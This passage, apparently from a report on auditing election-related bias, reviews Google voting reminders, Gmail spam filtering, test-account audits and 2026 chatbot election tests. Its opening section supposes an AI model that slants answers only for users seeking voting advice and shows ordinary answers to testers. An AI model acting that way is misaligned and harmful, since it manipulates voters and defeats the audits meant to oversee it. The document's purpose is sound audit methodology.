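An assistant could also slant its answers only when users ask for help choosing a candidate. In Pew's October survey, about 3% of adults had asked a chatbot for this help. That is about 6% of chatbot users, or 75,000 of the 1.25 million. At 60% turnout, 45,000 of them would vote. If a slanted conversation shifted their votes by 2.5 percentage points, 1,125 people would switch candidates and the lead would grow by 2,250 votes. This estimate treats points on the 0-to-100 scale as if they were votes. If users asked a month before voting and a third of the effect lasted, the lead would grow by 750 votes.

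| Who gets slanted answers | Voters reached | Share who switch | Votes added to the lead | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's supporters, if votes move as easily as policy opinions | 300,000 | 1% | 6,000 | 0.2% |
| Rival's supporters, if votes move a quarter as easily | 300,000 | 0.25% | 1,500 | 0.05% |
| Users who ask for help choosing, just before voting | 45,000 | 2.5% | 2,250 | 0.08% |
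| Users who ask for help choosing, a month before voting | 45,000 | 0.8% | 750 | 0.03% |

The first two rows are probably too high for ordinary use, because participants in the eight-week experiment were paid to keep chatting and the researchers added features to create openings. The last two rows are calculated as if everyone who asks gets a conversation as one-sided as those in the experiment, but most may get one that is far less one-sided. Such requests are also rare. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which about 0.5% concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

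Selectivity matters less for slanted answers than for reminders. A reminder sent to an evenly split public gains neither side anything, so it has to be selective to work. Slanting the answers for everybody would gain 1,875 votes, compared with 1,500 for selective slanting, because it would also reach the rival's supporters whom the assistant had misclassified. Slanting answers for the favoured candidate's supporters gains no votes, since they already back that candidate. A company that slanted answers selectively would therefore gain fewer votes, but a tester who posed as one of the favoured candidate's supporters would see only ordinary answers.

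## Google's voting prompts in 2020 and 2024

Epstein, who ran the laboratory experiments on rankings and alerts, has also tried to detect whether Google favours one side in real elections. Before the 2020 presidential election, he recruited 733 volunteers in Arizona, Florida and North Carolina and used software to record what they saw online. He reported that from October 26 to October 29, only his liberal volunteers got a voting reminder on Google's home page. If Google did this on purpose, it carried out something close to Zittrain's scenario.

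Three Republican U.S. senators, Ron Johnson, Ted Cruz and Mike Lee, raised the claim with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a letter on November 5, 2020, two days after the election. They quoted Epstein's account of how the difference in reminders ended. He said that on October 29 he sent material about his project to a New York Post reporter, believing that Google could read the newspaper's email. The Post canceled her article late that night, and from midnight until the end of Election Day all his volunteers got the reminder. Epstein concluded that Google had found out and stopped.

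The senators asked for an answer within a week. In his accompanying press release, *Senators Ask Google CEO to Explain Apparent Election-Related Disparities*, Sen. Ron Johnson stated as fact that Google had sent the reminder "only to individuals it profiled as liberal". Epstein's records of who got the reminder are not evidence that Google profiled anyone. Lee was more careful, writing "if it is true".

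Google does not appear to have answered the letter publicly, but Pichai made two related statements. After a hearing on October 28, Johnson had asked him whether Google was able to influence the election. Pichai replied in writing that many organisations hypothetically could, but that Google "makes no attempt to do so". His reply is in the printed record of the hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Does Section 230's Sweeping Immunity Enable Big Tech Bad Behavior?* (2023). In March 2021, in *Sundar Pichai's testimony before the U.S. House Committee on Energy & Commerce*, he said that Google had shown reminders on how to register and vote to "all our U.S. users", who saw them more than 2 billion times. Daily figures from Google could have settled the matter, but these statements do not, because both could be true even if Epstein's observation is correct. A conservative who first got the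 reminder on October 30 would still count among "all" users.

In *America's Digital Shield*, his 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Epstein later said that Google stopped its partisan reminders on the day the senators sent their letter. But by his own account in that letter, the partisan reminders had ended a week earlier.

### Testing the 2020 claim

To judge the claim, a reader would need to know:

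- how many liberals and how many conservatives opened Google's home page on each of the four days, and how many of each got the reminder
- which state each volunteer lived in, which browser and device they used, and whether they were signed in to a Google account
- when Google released the reminder, and to whom
- how and when Epstein recorded each volunteer's political leaning
- what the saved home pages looked like, including those with no reminder

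Neither the letter nor Epstein's spoken testimony contains this information. He cites conference presentations for the 2020 monitoring, but several of his laboratory experiments appeared in journals.

The counts matter because many people search from the browser's address bar and rarely open Google's home page. If 100 liberals and 100 conservatives in the panel had opened it in those four days, and Google had shown the reminder to three of them at random, there would be about a 12% chance that all three were liberals. With ten recipients, the chance that all were liberals would be below one in a thousand. The number of conservatives who opened the page matters just as much. If the reminder reached a random tenth of visitors and only ten conservatives visited, there would be a 35% chance that none of them saw it.

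It is unclear from Epstein's wording which case applies. He wrote that "all" of his field agents received the reminder from midnight on October 29, but that would be literally true only if all 733 had opened the home page within five days. He may have meant all the agents who opened it, which could be far fewer.

Even a difference too large for chance could have an innocent cause. Search Engine Journal described an earlier voter registration prompt on Google's home page that appeared only on desktop computers and that users could dismiss by clicking "No Thanks". Texans saw a more urgent version on their state's last day to register. Google may have also released the 2020 reminder state by state or browser by browser. But such a release would have left out every conservative only if the panel was very lopsided or there were very few visitors. Dismissals are a poor explanation because the conservatives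 did get the reminder a few days later.

There was also no earlier period for comparison, because Epstein's system became fully operational on October 26, the first day of the reported difference. If the software had failed to save home pages from some computers until someone fixed it on the Thursday, the records might have shown the same pattern. The most useful missing number is therefore how many home pages without a reminder the software saved from conservatives. A few hundred such pages would rule out this kind of fault.

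The claim that the email prompted Google to change its home page rests only on timing. For it to be true, someone at Google, or some system, must have noticed a message to a reporter and changed the page within hours. A staged release that happened to reach everyone four days before the election would have looked the same to the volunteers, so Epstein's data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

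His estimate of the consequences is too high in any case. He wrote that nationwide targeting of this kind could shift "millions of votes", partly because Americans see Google's home page 500 million times a day. But that figure includes repeated views by the same person. If 80 million registered supporters of one side got the reminder and nobody on the other side did, raising their turnout by 0.22 percentage points, the effect of a text from a stranger, would add 176,000 votes. An increase of 0.68 points would add 544,000. Adding two million votes would require an increase of 2.5 points, well above even the 1.38 points measured for social-pressure mail in prominent elections.

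*41 Times Google Has Interfered* (2024), a report by the conservative Media Research Center, attributes a larger shift of "at least 6 million votes" in 2020 to Google's search results and reminders together.

### The 2016 study and its vote totals

Epstein built his first panel for the 2016 election. He told Fox News in *Dr. Robert Epstein on Google's ability to affect the outcome of elections* that he saved more than 13,000 political searches made by 95 people in 24 states on Google, Bing and Yahoo. He found a strong bias towards Hillary Clinton on Google but not on the other two, which is a claim about slant rather than about whether Google treated some users differently from others.

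Kruzel's fact-check for PolitiFact, *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results* (2019), collected experts' objections. Epstein's team had used raters on a crowdsourcing site to judge whether the search results were biased. Ryan Singel of Stanford Law School complained that the researchers had never defined bias. In *Study shows Google was biased toward Clinton*, the conservative outlet TheBlaze asked whether Google had skewed the results or whether they reflected the news coverage available to it. If most newspapers criticised Trump more than Clinton, a search engine that ranked newspapers highly would produce pro-Clinton results without any rule about politics.

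A later study by Epstein shows how much a finding of bias depends on how bias is defined. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left*, he tracked 47,300 searches by dozens of undecided voters in three California congressional districts in 2018. Mainstream outlets dominated Google's results, while Bing and Yahoo more often showed sites such as Breitbart. Epstein thought Breitbart should have ranked higher because of its heavy traffic, and he suspected "a kind of blacklisting". Google said it ranked news by timeliness, relevance and authoritativeness. The comparison with Bing shows that the search engines differ, but it doesn't establish which of them is slanted.

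The exclusion of Gmail users is harder to defend. Their results were less biased than other people's, and the researchers discarded them, suggesting that Google might have recognised its observers through Gmail and sent them unbiased results. Excluding people because of their results pushes the average towards the researchers' conclusion. The researchers could have tested their suspicion by having a volunteer run the same search twice in a row, once signed in and once signed out. The suspicion is also a little odd, because Gmail users are among the people Google knows most about, so they would be the easiest voters for it to target.

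Epstein estimated from these data that Google's bias could have shifted between 2.6 million and 10.4 million votes. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a computer scientist and communication scholar at Northwestern University, told Kruzel that the paper did not contain enough information to judge the calculation. Kruzel asked Epstein for the formula and got no answer. Epstein told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that the range depends on how aggressively Google used the techniques he had been studying, such as biased rankings and answer boxes. This suggests that he projected the totals from effects measured in the laboratory, on people who mostly knew little about the candidates. He projected a shift of 35,455 votes in the three California districts. Ramesh Srinivasan, who studies technology and politics at UCLA, questioned how many undecided voters use Google to make up their minds.

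Epstein has responded to some of his critics and supporters. Donald Trump tweeted in 2019 that Google had manipulated up to 16 million votes. According to The Daily Signal's *4 Things to Know About Trump's New Voter Fraud Claim*, Epstein corrected the number and said he had "never claimed that Google deliberately manipulated the 2016 election". Clinton had dismissed the study as based on 21 undecided voters, but those voters were only part of the panel of 95.

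His 2023 testimony is hard to reconcile with that caution. He told the senators that Google had "shifted more than 2.6 million votes" to Clinton "using subliminal techniques". He thus presented the low end of a speculative range as an established minimum. He also predicted that Google could shift between 6.4 million and 25.5 million votes in 2024 if nobody monitored it. That is roughly 4% to 16% of the votes cast that year, whereas campaign advertising probably changes the choice of less than 1% of voters.

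Epstein is right, though, that somebody has to look at real people's screens, much as Nielsen does with television viewers, because companies personalise what they show. By the end of 2023 his panel had more than 13,000 voters in all 50 states. A panel that size could easily test the 2020 claim in a later election if he published the counts.

### What a sound volunteer panel needs

The best comparison comes from Ronald Robertson, a former collaborator of Epstein's who co-wrote the 2015 paper on the search experiments and worked on the 2016 monitoring. He then led a separate study of what people see on Google, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022), which Nature published in 2023. The published analysis covers 102,114 pages of search results from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 pages from 418 people in 2020,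 according to Northeastern University.

Robertson and colleagues recruited participants through the survey companies YouGov and PureSpectrum. Participants first answered a survey and could then choose to install a browser extension that saved Google's results as they appeared on the screen. People who agree to this are not typical of the public, so the sample is a poor guide to national averages. It is more useful for comparing the parties, as long as supporters of both join in the same way and at about the same time. If researchers recruited liberals through one advertisement and conservatives through another two weeks later, any difference between the groups might come from their browsers or ages instead of their politics.

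The survey also recorded each person's political leaning on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. It is best to record leaning before looking at exposure, because a researcher who already knows who got the reminder can easily sort doubtful cases to fit the theory.

To measure slant, the researchers gave each news site a score between −1 (only Democrats shared it on Twitter) and 1 (only Republicans did). They averaged the scores on each page of results, giving more weight to sites near the top. They compared the sites Google showed people, the sites people visited from the results, and all the sites they visited online.

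| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they visited from Google's results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the gap between the parties in what Google showed people was about as large as the difference between the scores of The Washington Post and The New York Times. The gap in all the news they visited matched the difference between Fox News and Breitbart, so people's own choices separated the parties far more than Google did. The small gaps in what Google showed people also shrank or became inconsistent when the researchers accounted for age, other personal characteristics and search terms.

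Accounting for search terms makes sense if the aim is to separate Google's choices from the user's, but it could hide one kind of selectivity. If a search engine responded differently to phrases that mostly Republicans use, researchers who held the phrases constant would attribute the difference to users.

The study does not test Epstein's 2020 claim, because Robertson and colleagues saved pages of search results, not Google's home page. They also covered only desktop computers and the first page of results, and they scored whole news sites, so they would miss a slanted article on a generally balanced site. Their design would still work for studying reminders if visits were matched more closely in time. An analyst would compare liberals and conservatives who opened the same page on the same day, in the same state and browser, and count visits both with and without a reminder. A two-month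 average is good enough for measuring the general slant of the news, but it would obscure a four-day difference in reminders.

Researchers whose panel saves hundreds of thousands of pages should also publish their analysis plan in advance. If they compare liberals and conservatives on 100 features of those pages at the usual 5% significance level, they should expect about five significant differences even if Google treats everyone identically. A dated plan shows which comparison they intended to make. A difference found outside the plan may still be real, but they should check it on new data before raising it with Google.

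A panel studying AI assistants could collect whole conversations through data donation, in which users download their ChatGPT history and give it to researchers. Zaman and Garimella's study of Indian users shows that some people will do this. Donated histories would let an auditor check whether an assistant brought up voting, when, and with whom. But the downloaded file might not include a banner displayed next to the conversation or a phone notification, so a panel looking for reminders would probably have to record the screen as well.

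Slanted answers from an AI assistant would be harder to compare, because two people rarely ask the same political question in the same words, and the answer may depend on months of earlier chats. An auditor could ask volunteers on both political sides to put an identical question to their own accounts on the same day. This would keep the question constant while using real chat histories, but it would measure answers to a question the volunteers would not have asked on their own. Privacy is another obstacle, since chat histories contain so much personal information.

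### "Where can I vote for Harris"

On Election Day, November 5, 2024, people noticed that searching Google for "where can I vote for Harris" produced a box where they could enter their address to find their polling place. The same search with "Trump" produced news stories and ordinary links. Trump's supporters were already suspicious of Google. In September, he had threatened to prosecute the company, claiming it showed only bad stories about him (Fortune, 2024). A pro-Trump account on X posted a video of the search, and Elon Musk shared the claim, asking whether others were seeing this too.

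In 2024, Google showed a "where to vote" box for searches that named Harris but not for those that named Trump, and anyone with a browser could reproduce the difference. FactCheck.org tested other names for its article *Google's 'Where to Vote' Search Result Reflects Quirk of Candidate Surname* (2024). The box also appeared for "Vance", Trump's running mate, and for Jones, Davis, Williams, Franklin and Johnson. A note that readers added to a post on X about the difference listed Kamala, Trump and Walz as names that did not bring up the box. Harris is a county in Texas and Vance is a county in North Carolina, and Google's software had apparently treated "Harris" as the place where the user wanted to vote.

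The running mates are the most informative cases, because political favouritism and a mix-up over place names lead to opposite predictions for them.

| Name in the search | Expected if Google favoured Democrats | Expected if place names triggered the box | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | Box | Box | Box |
| Trump | No box | No box | No box |
| Vance | No box | Box | Box |
| Walz | Box | No box | No box |

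The original comparison of Harris and Trump fits both explanations equally well, so repeating it would not have helped anyone choose between them. Adding Harris's first name also made the box disappear, presumably because the software then recognised a person. A rule meant to help her would be very unlikely to fail on her full name.

Google gave the same explanation less than an hour after Musk's post and said that few people search for polling places this way. It soon fixed the problem. Musk replied, "Thanks for the clarification." The names themselves also supported the explanation, so readers did not have to rely on Google's statement alone.

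Some critics were unconvinced. The Federalist's *Google Forced to Fix Search Engine After Getting Caught Interfering in Election* (2024) objected that the box also worked for addresses outside Harris County. But the county's name only made the box appear. The box itself was a general tool for finding polling places, and it accepted addresses from anywhere. Other critics, posting on X, treated Google's promise of a fix as a confession.

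The mix-up was a selective nudge, though a tiny and apparently accidental one. People who ask where to vote for Harris probably plan to vote for her, so more of her supporters than Trump's would have seen the box after this kind of search. Trump's supporters could get the same box by typing "where can I vote", and those who included his name still got links to voting information.

Outsiders explained the Harris search results within hours because they could repeat the search and change one word at a time. Epstein's volunteers could have run a similar test in October 2020, while the reminder was still missing from conservatives' home pages. A conservative could have signed out of Google, or opened the page in a different browser, while a liberal in the same state did the same. If the reminder had appeared as soon as the conservative signed out, the account would have been the likely cause.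 If it had appeared only in the other browser, a political cause would have looked much less likely. The senators wrote to Pichai after the election, when nobody could run the test anymore.

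## Test accounts that pose as voters

Volunteers differ in more than their politics, so it is hard to tell why one group got a reminder and the other did not. Test accounts avoid much of this problem because the auditor can make them alike except for their political leaning. The auditor has the accounts make the same request at the same time, then compares what the system shows each group.

*Web Search Personalization during the US 2020 Election* (Matter and Hodler, 2025) studied Google Search using 150 synthetic users, which are programs that browse the web much as people do. Six were placed in each of 25 American cities, with two posing as Democrats, two as Republicans and two as people with no party. An earlier version, *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022), says the programs ran from October 22, 2020, to February 8, 2021.

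### How to build a Democrat and a Republican

Matter and Hodler gave each simulated user its own browser and device settings and an internet connection in its city. Outside tools confirmed that the 150 users would appear to websites as different people in the right places. Because every city had equal numbers of users from each party, a prompt that Google showed only in Phoenix would have reached both parties equally.

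The users also needed a history that revealed their politics. The researchers used 140 million tweets about the 2018 midterms to pick 100 websites that mainly Democratic supporters linked to and 100 that mainly Republican supporters linked to. They gave each partisan user ten of its side's sites to visit regularly, along with search terms typical of that side, such as "clean energy" for Democrats. For the search terms, they chose phrases that one party's members of Congress used far more than the other's and that the public also typed into Google.

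Matter and Hodler (2024) checked these terms against the 2020 election results in their online appendix. Donald Trump tended to do better in states where people searched more for the Republican terms than the Democratic ones, with a correlation of 0.49. This is some evidence that the terms reflect a state's politics, but weaker evidence about individuals.

Every day, all 150 users typed the same two searches about the election, taken from Google's lists of trending searches. "Polling station" was one of them. The researchers saved everything the users sent and received. They scored each page of results from −100 (liberal) to 100 (conservative), using five published ratings of websites and giving more weight to sites near the top.

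### What Google showed them

On a 200-point scale, Republican users got results 0.10 points more conservative than Democratic users in the same cities did. The difference between Republican and Democratic cities was nearly ten times as large. The intervals below are approximate and follow from the test statistics in the appendix.

| Comparison | How much more conservative the Republican side's results were | 95% interval |
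|---|---|---|
| Republican and Democratic users | 0.10 | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| Republican and Democratic cities, all results | 0.96 | 0.2 to 1.7 |
| Republican and Democratic cities, local news only | 4.31 | 1.9 to 6.7 |

Local news sites explain much of the gap between cities. Google shows people their local newspapers and television stations, and those in liberal cities have more liberal ratings. An auditor who had put all the Democrats in San Francisco and all the Republicans in Colorado Springs might have attributed this gap to the users' politics.

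A finding of no difference is only convincing if the system responded to the histories at all, and here it did. Once a user had visited its preferred sites more than 150 times, its election search results contained 0.56 more of them than after 50 visits or fewer, against an average of about two. But the sites that benefited were mostly popular and fairly centrist. The strongly partisan sites that defined the users' identities almost never reached the first page, whatever the user had read before.

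Individual pages also varied a lot for reasons unrelated to party. Two users who typed the same search on the same day typically shared about six of eight sites. Even searches made within 36 seconds of each other produced noticeably different lists. Anyone comparing one Democrat's page with one Republican's would therefore find differences, and would need to know how much two Democrats' pages differ to interpret them.

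The average page scored about −37, well towards the liberal end. Users of both parties got much the same pages, so the result concerns overall slant rather than selective treatment. As with Epstein's 2016 study, the score may only reflect which news organisations dominate searches about elections.

The study's main weakness is that none of the users had logged in to a Google account. *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (2018) found that logged-in people get more personalised results. Google might have a logged-in user's age, address and years of searches, so the small gap of 0.10 points may not apply to them. The study also covered only large cities and left out rural America. Even the most Republican of the cities, Colorado Springs, gave Republicans only 59.6% of its vote in 2016.

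Matter and Hodler's users were already active from October 26 to 29, 2020, when Epstein reported that only his liberal volunteers got a voting reminder on Google's home page. Two of the cities, Phoenix and Jacksonville, are in states where he had volunteers. The published analysis covers search results and not the home page, but the home page was one of the 100 popular sites that the users visited at random. About four Democrats and four Republicans would have opened it by chance in those four days. If the users also started their searches there, the saved traffic could contain hundreds of copies of the page from each side. Checking it would take little work and would test Epstein's claim, at least for people who were not logged in.

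### How many accounts a test needs

If a system always reminds one side and never the other, five accounts per side are enough to detect it. Suppose the system ignores politics and five of the ten accounts get the reminder. There are 252 ways to choose five accounts out of ten, and only two of them put all five on the same side, so the chance of such a split is 0.8%. Four accounts per side would barely be enough (2.9%), with little margin if an account fails.

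Smaller gaps need many more accounts. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, the usual approximation is:

accounts per side = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each side that get the reminder. If they are 50% and 45%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 accounts per side. The same formula works for turnout, with voters in place of accounts.

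| Difference to detect | Number needed on each side |
|---|---|
| Reminder shown to 100% and 0% | 5 accounts |
| Reminder shown to 30% and 20% | about 300 accounts |
| Reminder shown to 50% and 45% | about 1,560 accounts |
| Turnout of 60.22% and 60% | about 780,000 voters |

An audit the size of Matter and Hodler's, with 50 partisan users on each side, could reliably detect a gap between the sides in who gets a one-time reminder only if the gap were at least about 28 percentage points, for example 64% and 36%. Repeating the test every day helps if the reminder changes from day to day, but helps much less if the system has permanently assigned each user to a category, because testing the same user again then gives the same result.

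The last row of the table shows why it is better to audit exposure than votes. Test accounts can't vote, so an auditor would need real voters to measure turnout. In the earlier example of a state with 5 million registered voters, the assistant reminds 625,000 people and leaves out another 625,000. Even if a court gave the auditor both lists and everyone's voting record, and the company had drawn the lists at random, the auditor would have only about a 70% chance of detecting an effect of 0.22 percentage points. In fact, the lists would not be random, because one consists mostly of one party's supporters, whose turnout may differ for many other reasons. By contrast, about a dozen test accounts per side would be enough to reveal the gap in exposure.

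### When many accounts count as few

These numbers are valid only if the accounts are independent of each other, which is hard to achieve when one team builds them all. If the five Democratic accounts run on one version of a browser and the five Republican accounts on another, even a perfect split is weak evidence of political targeting, because the browser difference could also explain it.

The same problem reduces the effective size of large samples. Suppose an auditor runs 1,560 accounts per side in single-party batches of 40 that share a server. If the correlation between accounts in a batch is only 0.05, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95, and the 1,560 accounts give about as much information as 530 independent ones. Mixing the parties within each batch removes most of the problem, because anything that affects the server then affects both sides. Matter and Hodler's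 use of six users per city does the same for anything that depends on location.

Realistic behaviour is harder to arrange than balance. The leaning of a synthetic Republican that reads partisan sites every day is much easier to infer than that of a real one who mostly looks up recipes and football scores, so an audit could overstate how differently the system treats ordinary voters. A new account also lacks the purchases, contacts and old messages that might reveal a real person's politics, which could make the audit understate the difference. An auditor would need weeks or months of plausible conversation through a test account to learn much about how an AI assistant with a memory of past chats treats long-standing users. A company may also treat accounts it recognises as test accounts differently from real users' accounts.

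One partial remedy is to create accounts for several kinds of Republican, from the devoted to the barely interested, and see whether the gap grows as the accounts become more clearly partisan. Researchers can then check the results against data from real users. For example, in Robertson, Jiang and colleagues' *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018), 187 people let researchers collect their Google results through a browser extension.

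### Gmail's spam filter in 2020

The test-account audit with the largest political consequences was about email. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) created 102 accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They signed every account up for messages from Joe Biden, Donald Trump and 234 candidates for Congress. The accounts received 318,108 emails between July and November 2020.

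Each account subscribed to emails from both parties, so none posed as a supporter of either. The test compared how often Republican and Democratic campaign emails landed in the spam folder. If Republican emails landed there more often, Republican supporters would see fewer of the reminders and appeals they had asked for, even though the filter had no information about their politics.

The researchers left 22 accounts on each service untouched. In these accounts, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails to spam, compared with 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook sent more Democratic emails to spam (95.8%) than Republican ones (75.4%). Yahoo also filtered Democratic emails more often, by 14.2 percentage points. The fictional owners' age, sex and ethnicity made no difference.

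The other 12 accounts on each service tested whether users could change this, with four accounts for each kind of behaviour.

| What the user did | Republican emails Gmail sent to spam | Democratic emails Gmail sent to spam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.6% | 8.2% |
| Moved everything in the inbox to spam | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Moved everything in spam to the inbox | 5.3% | 0% |

Reading the emails had almost no effect. But Gmail's filtering changed sharply as soon as a user moved messages out of the spam folder, and after five rounds nearly every email reached the inbox. The 67.6% figure therefore applies to people who sign up for a campaign's emails and never touch the spam folder. Many voters may fit that description, since people seldom look there, but some do not.

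### What could explain the gap

The gap in Gmail is far too large to be chance, but the 318,108 emails are much weaker evidence about its cause than one might expect from their number. Most are copies of the same messages in different accounts. Each account received about 3,100 emails on average, from 126 Democratic and 110 Republican campaigns. Many of those campaigns shared technical suppliers, so a single filtering decision about one supplier could affect thousands of emails.

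Iqbal and colleagues tried to rule out explanations other than party by pairing Republican and Democratic emails with similar features, such as length, number of links, capital letters and topic. The gap in Gmail stayed above 40 percentage points in every comparison. They concluded that the sender's party appeared to play a role.

The matching doesn't fully support that conclusion, because two emails with similar text can come from senders with very different reputations. Four marketing companies sent more than 80% of Republican emails, and four sent more than 80% of Democratic emails, but only Amazon and MailGun were on both lists. Iqbal and colleagues left the sending company out of the matching because they thought it unlikely that a filter would penalise such large firms. Anyone could use the researchers' published data to run a simple check, comparing only the emails that both parties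 sent through Amazon and MailGun.

Email volume is another possible explanation. Gmail tended to put a larger share of a party's email in spam in weeks when that party sent more, with a correlation of about 0.45 for each party. Iqbal and colleagues mention that the filter could also have learned from real users who marked Republican campaigns' emails as spam. They wrote that they had no reason to think any of the services had set out to influence voters.

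Google (2022) made several of these points in its reply to a Republican complaint. It said its filters use the sender's internet address and domain, whether large senders have authenticated themselves, and above all what users do with the emails. The study did not account for the senders' technical settings, even though a badly configured domain can send nearly all of a campaign's email to spam. Google also quoted one of the study's lead authors, who had told The Washington Post that "Gmail isn't biased like the way it's being portrayed".

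Google's objection that 34 accounts were too few for a service with 1.5 billion users is weaker. The number of accounts an audit needs depends on the size of the gap and how much the accounts vary, and hardly at all on how many users the service has. The 22 untouched accounts gave very similar results, so another thousand like them would have added little. The study would have gained much more from additional senders or better control over them.

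An auditor could get that control by sending copies of Republican and Democratic appeals from new domains with identical settings. This would test whether the text causes the gap. If the gap disappeared, the campaigns' own reputations and settings would be the likely cause.

### Regulators and courts

Three Republican Party committees filed the complaint with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in April 2022. They argued that the filter was an illegal corporate contribution to Biden and other Democrats. The commissioners rejected this argument 6–0, according to the docket, FEC's *MUR #7991*. The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023) explains that a contribution must have the purpose of influencing an election, and that Google had credibly said it ran the filter for commercial reasons and without regard to politics. The commission had long held that activity undertaken for commercial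 reasons is not a contribution, even when a candidate benefits from it.

So the FEC did not decide whether Gmail had treated the parties equally, and under its reasoning it didn't need to. This limits what an audit can achieve under American campaign finance law, because test accounts can show that a platform treated one side worse, but whether that was illegal depends on the platform's reasons.

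The Republican National Committee (RNC) also sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail had sent its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September of that year. According to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*, the suit cited the 2020 audit. That audit covered candidates' emails from two years before the alleged filtering and none from the committee.

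On January 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc.* (2026). The RNC was not a Gmail user, so it could not sue under California's civil rights law. It could not get an injunction either, because the RNC itself said the problem had stopped in October 2022. The judges added that making Google liable to senders might discourage useful spam filtering. They ruled on whether the complaint stated a valid legal claim and did not weigh the evidence of bias.

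Goldman (2026), in the law blog post *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter*, wrote that this evidence "has never been credible" and that Republican emails may simply have looked more like spam. He is right that nobody has shown intent, but Gmail did treat the two parties' emails differently. Resemblance to spam can't fully explain that difference, because Outlook and Yahoo filtered the Democrats' emails more.

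The dispute continued outside the courts in August 2025, when Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering might break consumer protection law. His letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (2025), relied on news reports and complaints, including a report that Gmail had flagged links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising site, as suspicious. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the letter did not announce an investigation and that Google denied any political bias. A test using five pairs of accounts could have checked the WinRed report in an afternoon. The two accounts in each pair would receive the same email, except that one version would link to WinRed and the other to its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue.

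Google then changed its rules so that, from September 8, 2026, political committees can avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering if they meet its verification and security requirements and keep their spam rate below 0.3% (Horne, 2026, *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails*). The programme is open to both parties, but it may not give them equal exposure, because a party whose campaigns send more emails, or more irritating ones, will lose the exemption more often.

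The limit also creates a new problem for auditors. If the spam rate is the share of recipients who mark an email as spam, three complaints would put a campaign with 1,000 Gmail subscribers at the limit. Four test accounts that moved its emails to spam, as Iqbal and colleagues' accounts did in 2020, could keep the campaign's emails out of other people's inboxes.

### Feeds on TikTok and X

Social media feeds are harder to judge than reminders or spam folders because they are supposed to differ between users. A feed based on what people watch will show Republicans more Republican videos and Democrats more Democratic ones. Auditors therefore compare how strongly the feed leans Republican for Republicans with how strongly it leans Democratic for Democrats.

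*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes 323 experiments with test accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. The researchers first showed each account one party's videos, then recorded what TikTok recommended. The accounts watched about 394,000 videos. Accounts that started with Republican videos got about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than accounts that started with Democratic videos, which got about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side.

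The gap remained after the researchers accounted for likes, views and other measures of popularity, and it came mainly from videos attacking the other party. This is good evidence of unequal exposure but weaker evidence that TikTok made a political choice, because a system that promotes whatever holds people's attention could produce the same pattern if attacks on Democrats held attention better.

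Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, used 120 test accounts to study X for six weeks before the same election. Accounts on both sides saw more from people who shared their politics. New accounts with no political history got feeds that leaned right. An audit that only compared Democrats with Republicans would have missed that lean, so it is worth including some accounts with no political leaning.

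### Legal risk

Many companies' terms of service forbid fake accounts or automated browsing, and American researchers long worried that breaking those terms might be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Christo Wilson, who co-wrote the 2018 study involving 187 volunteers, and other researchers sued the government over this. They wanted to create fictional job seekers to test employment websites for discrimination.

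In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington held that merely violating a website's terms of service by creating fake accounts is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The judge then dismissed the case because the researchers who had sued no longer faced a threat of prosecution. The ruling helps auditors, but other courts don't have to follow it. It also covers only criminal law, so a company can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

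Account closures may be the bigger practical danger. Auditors have only a few days to observe an election reminder, and if they lose their Republican accounts on the Monday before the election, they cannot build new ones with months of history by Tuesday.

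## Tests of chatbots before the 2026 US midterms

Several groups put thousands of election questions to AI chatbots in 2026. Some tested whether the answers were accurate, some whether they favored one side, and a few whether they changed with the user's political leaning. Detecting selective nudging requires comparing the answers that different users get, which most of these tests did not do.

### Accuracy

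In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). They wrote 20 questions for each of ten states and asked them in English and Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. For each state, 15 of the questions covered ordinary matters such as registration, identification and voting by mail. In English, 29% of the answers to these questions were incomplete, outdated or wrong. Most of those were correct but incomplete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

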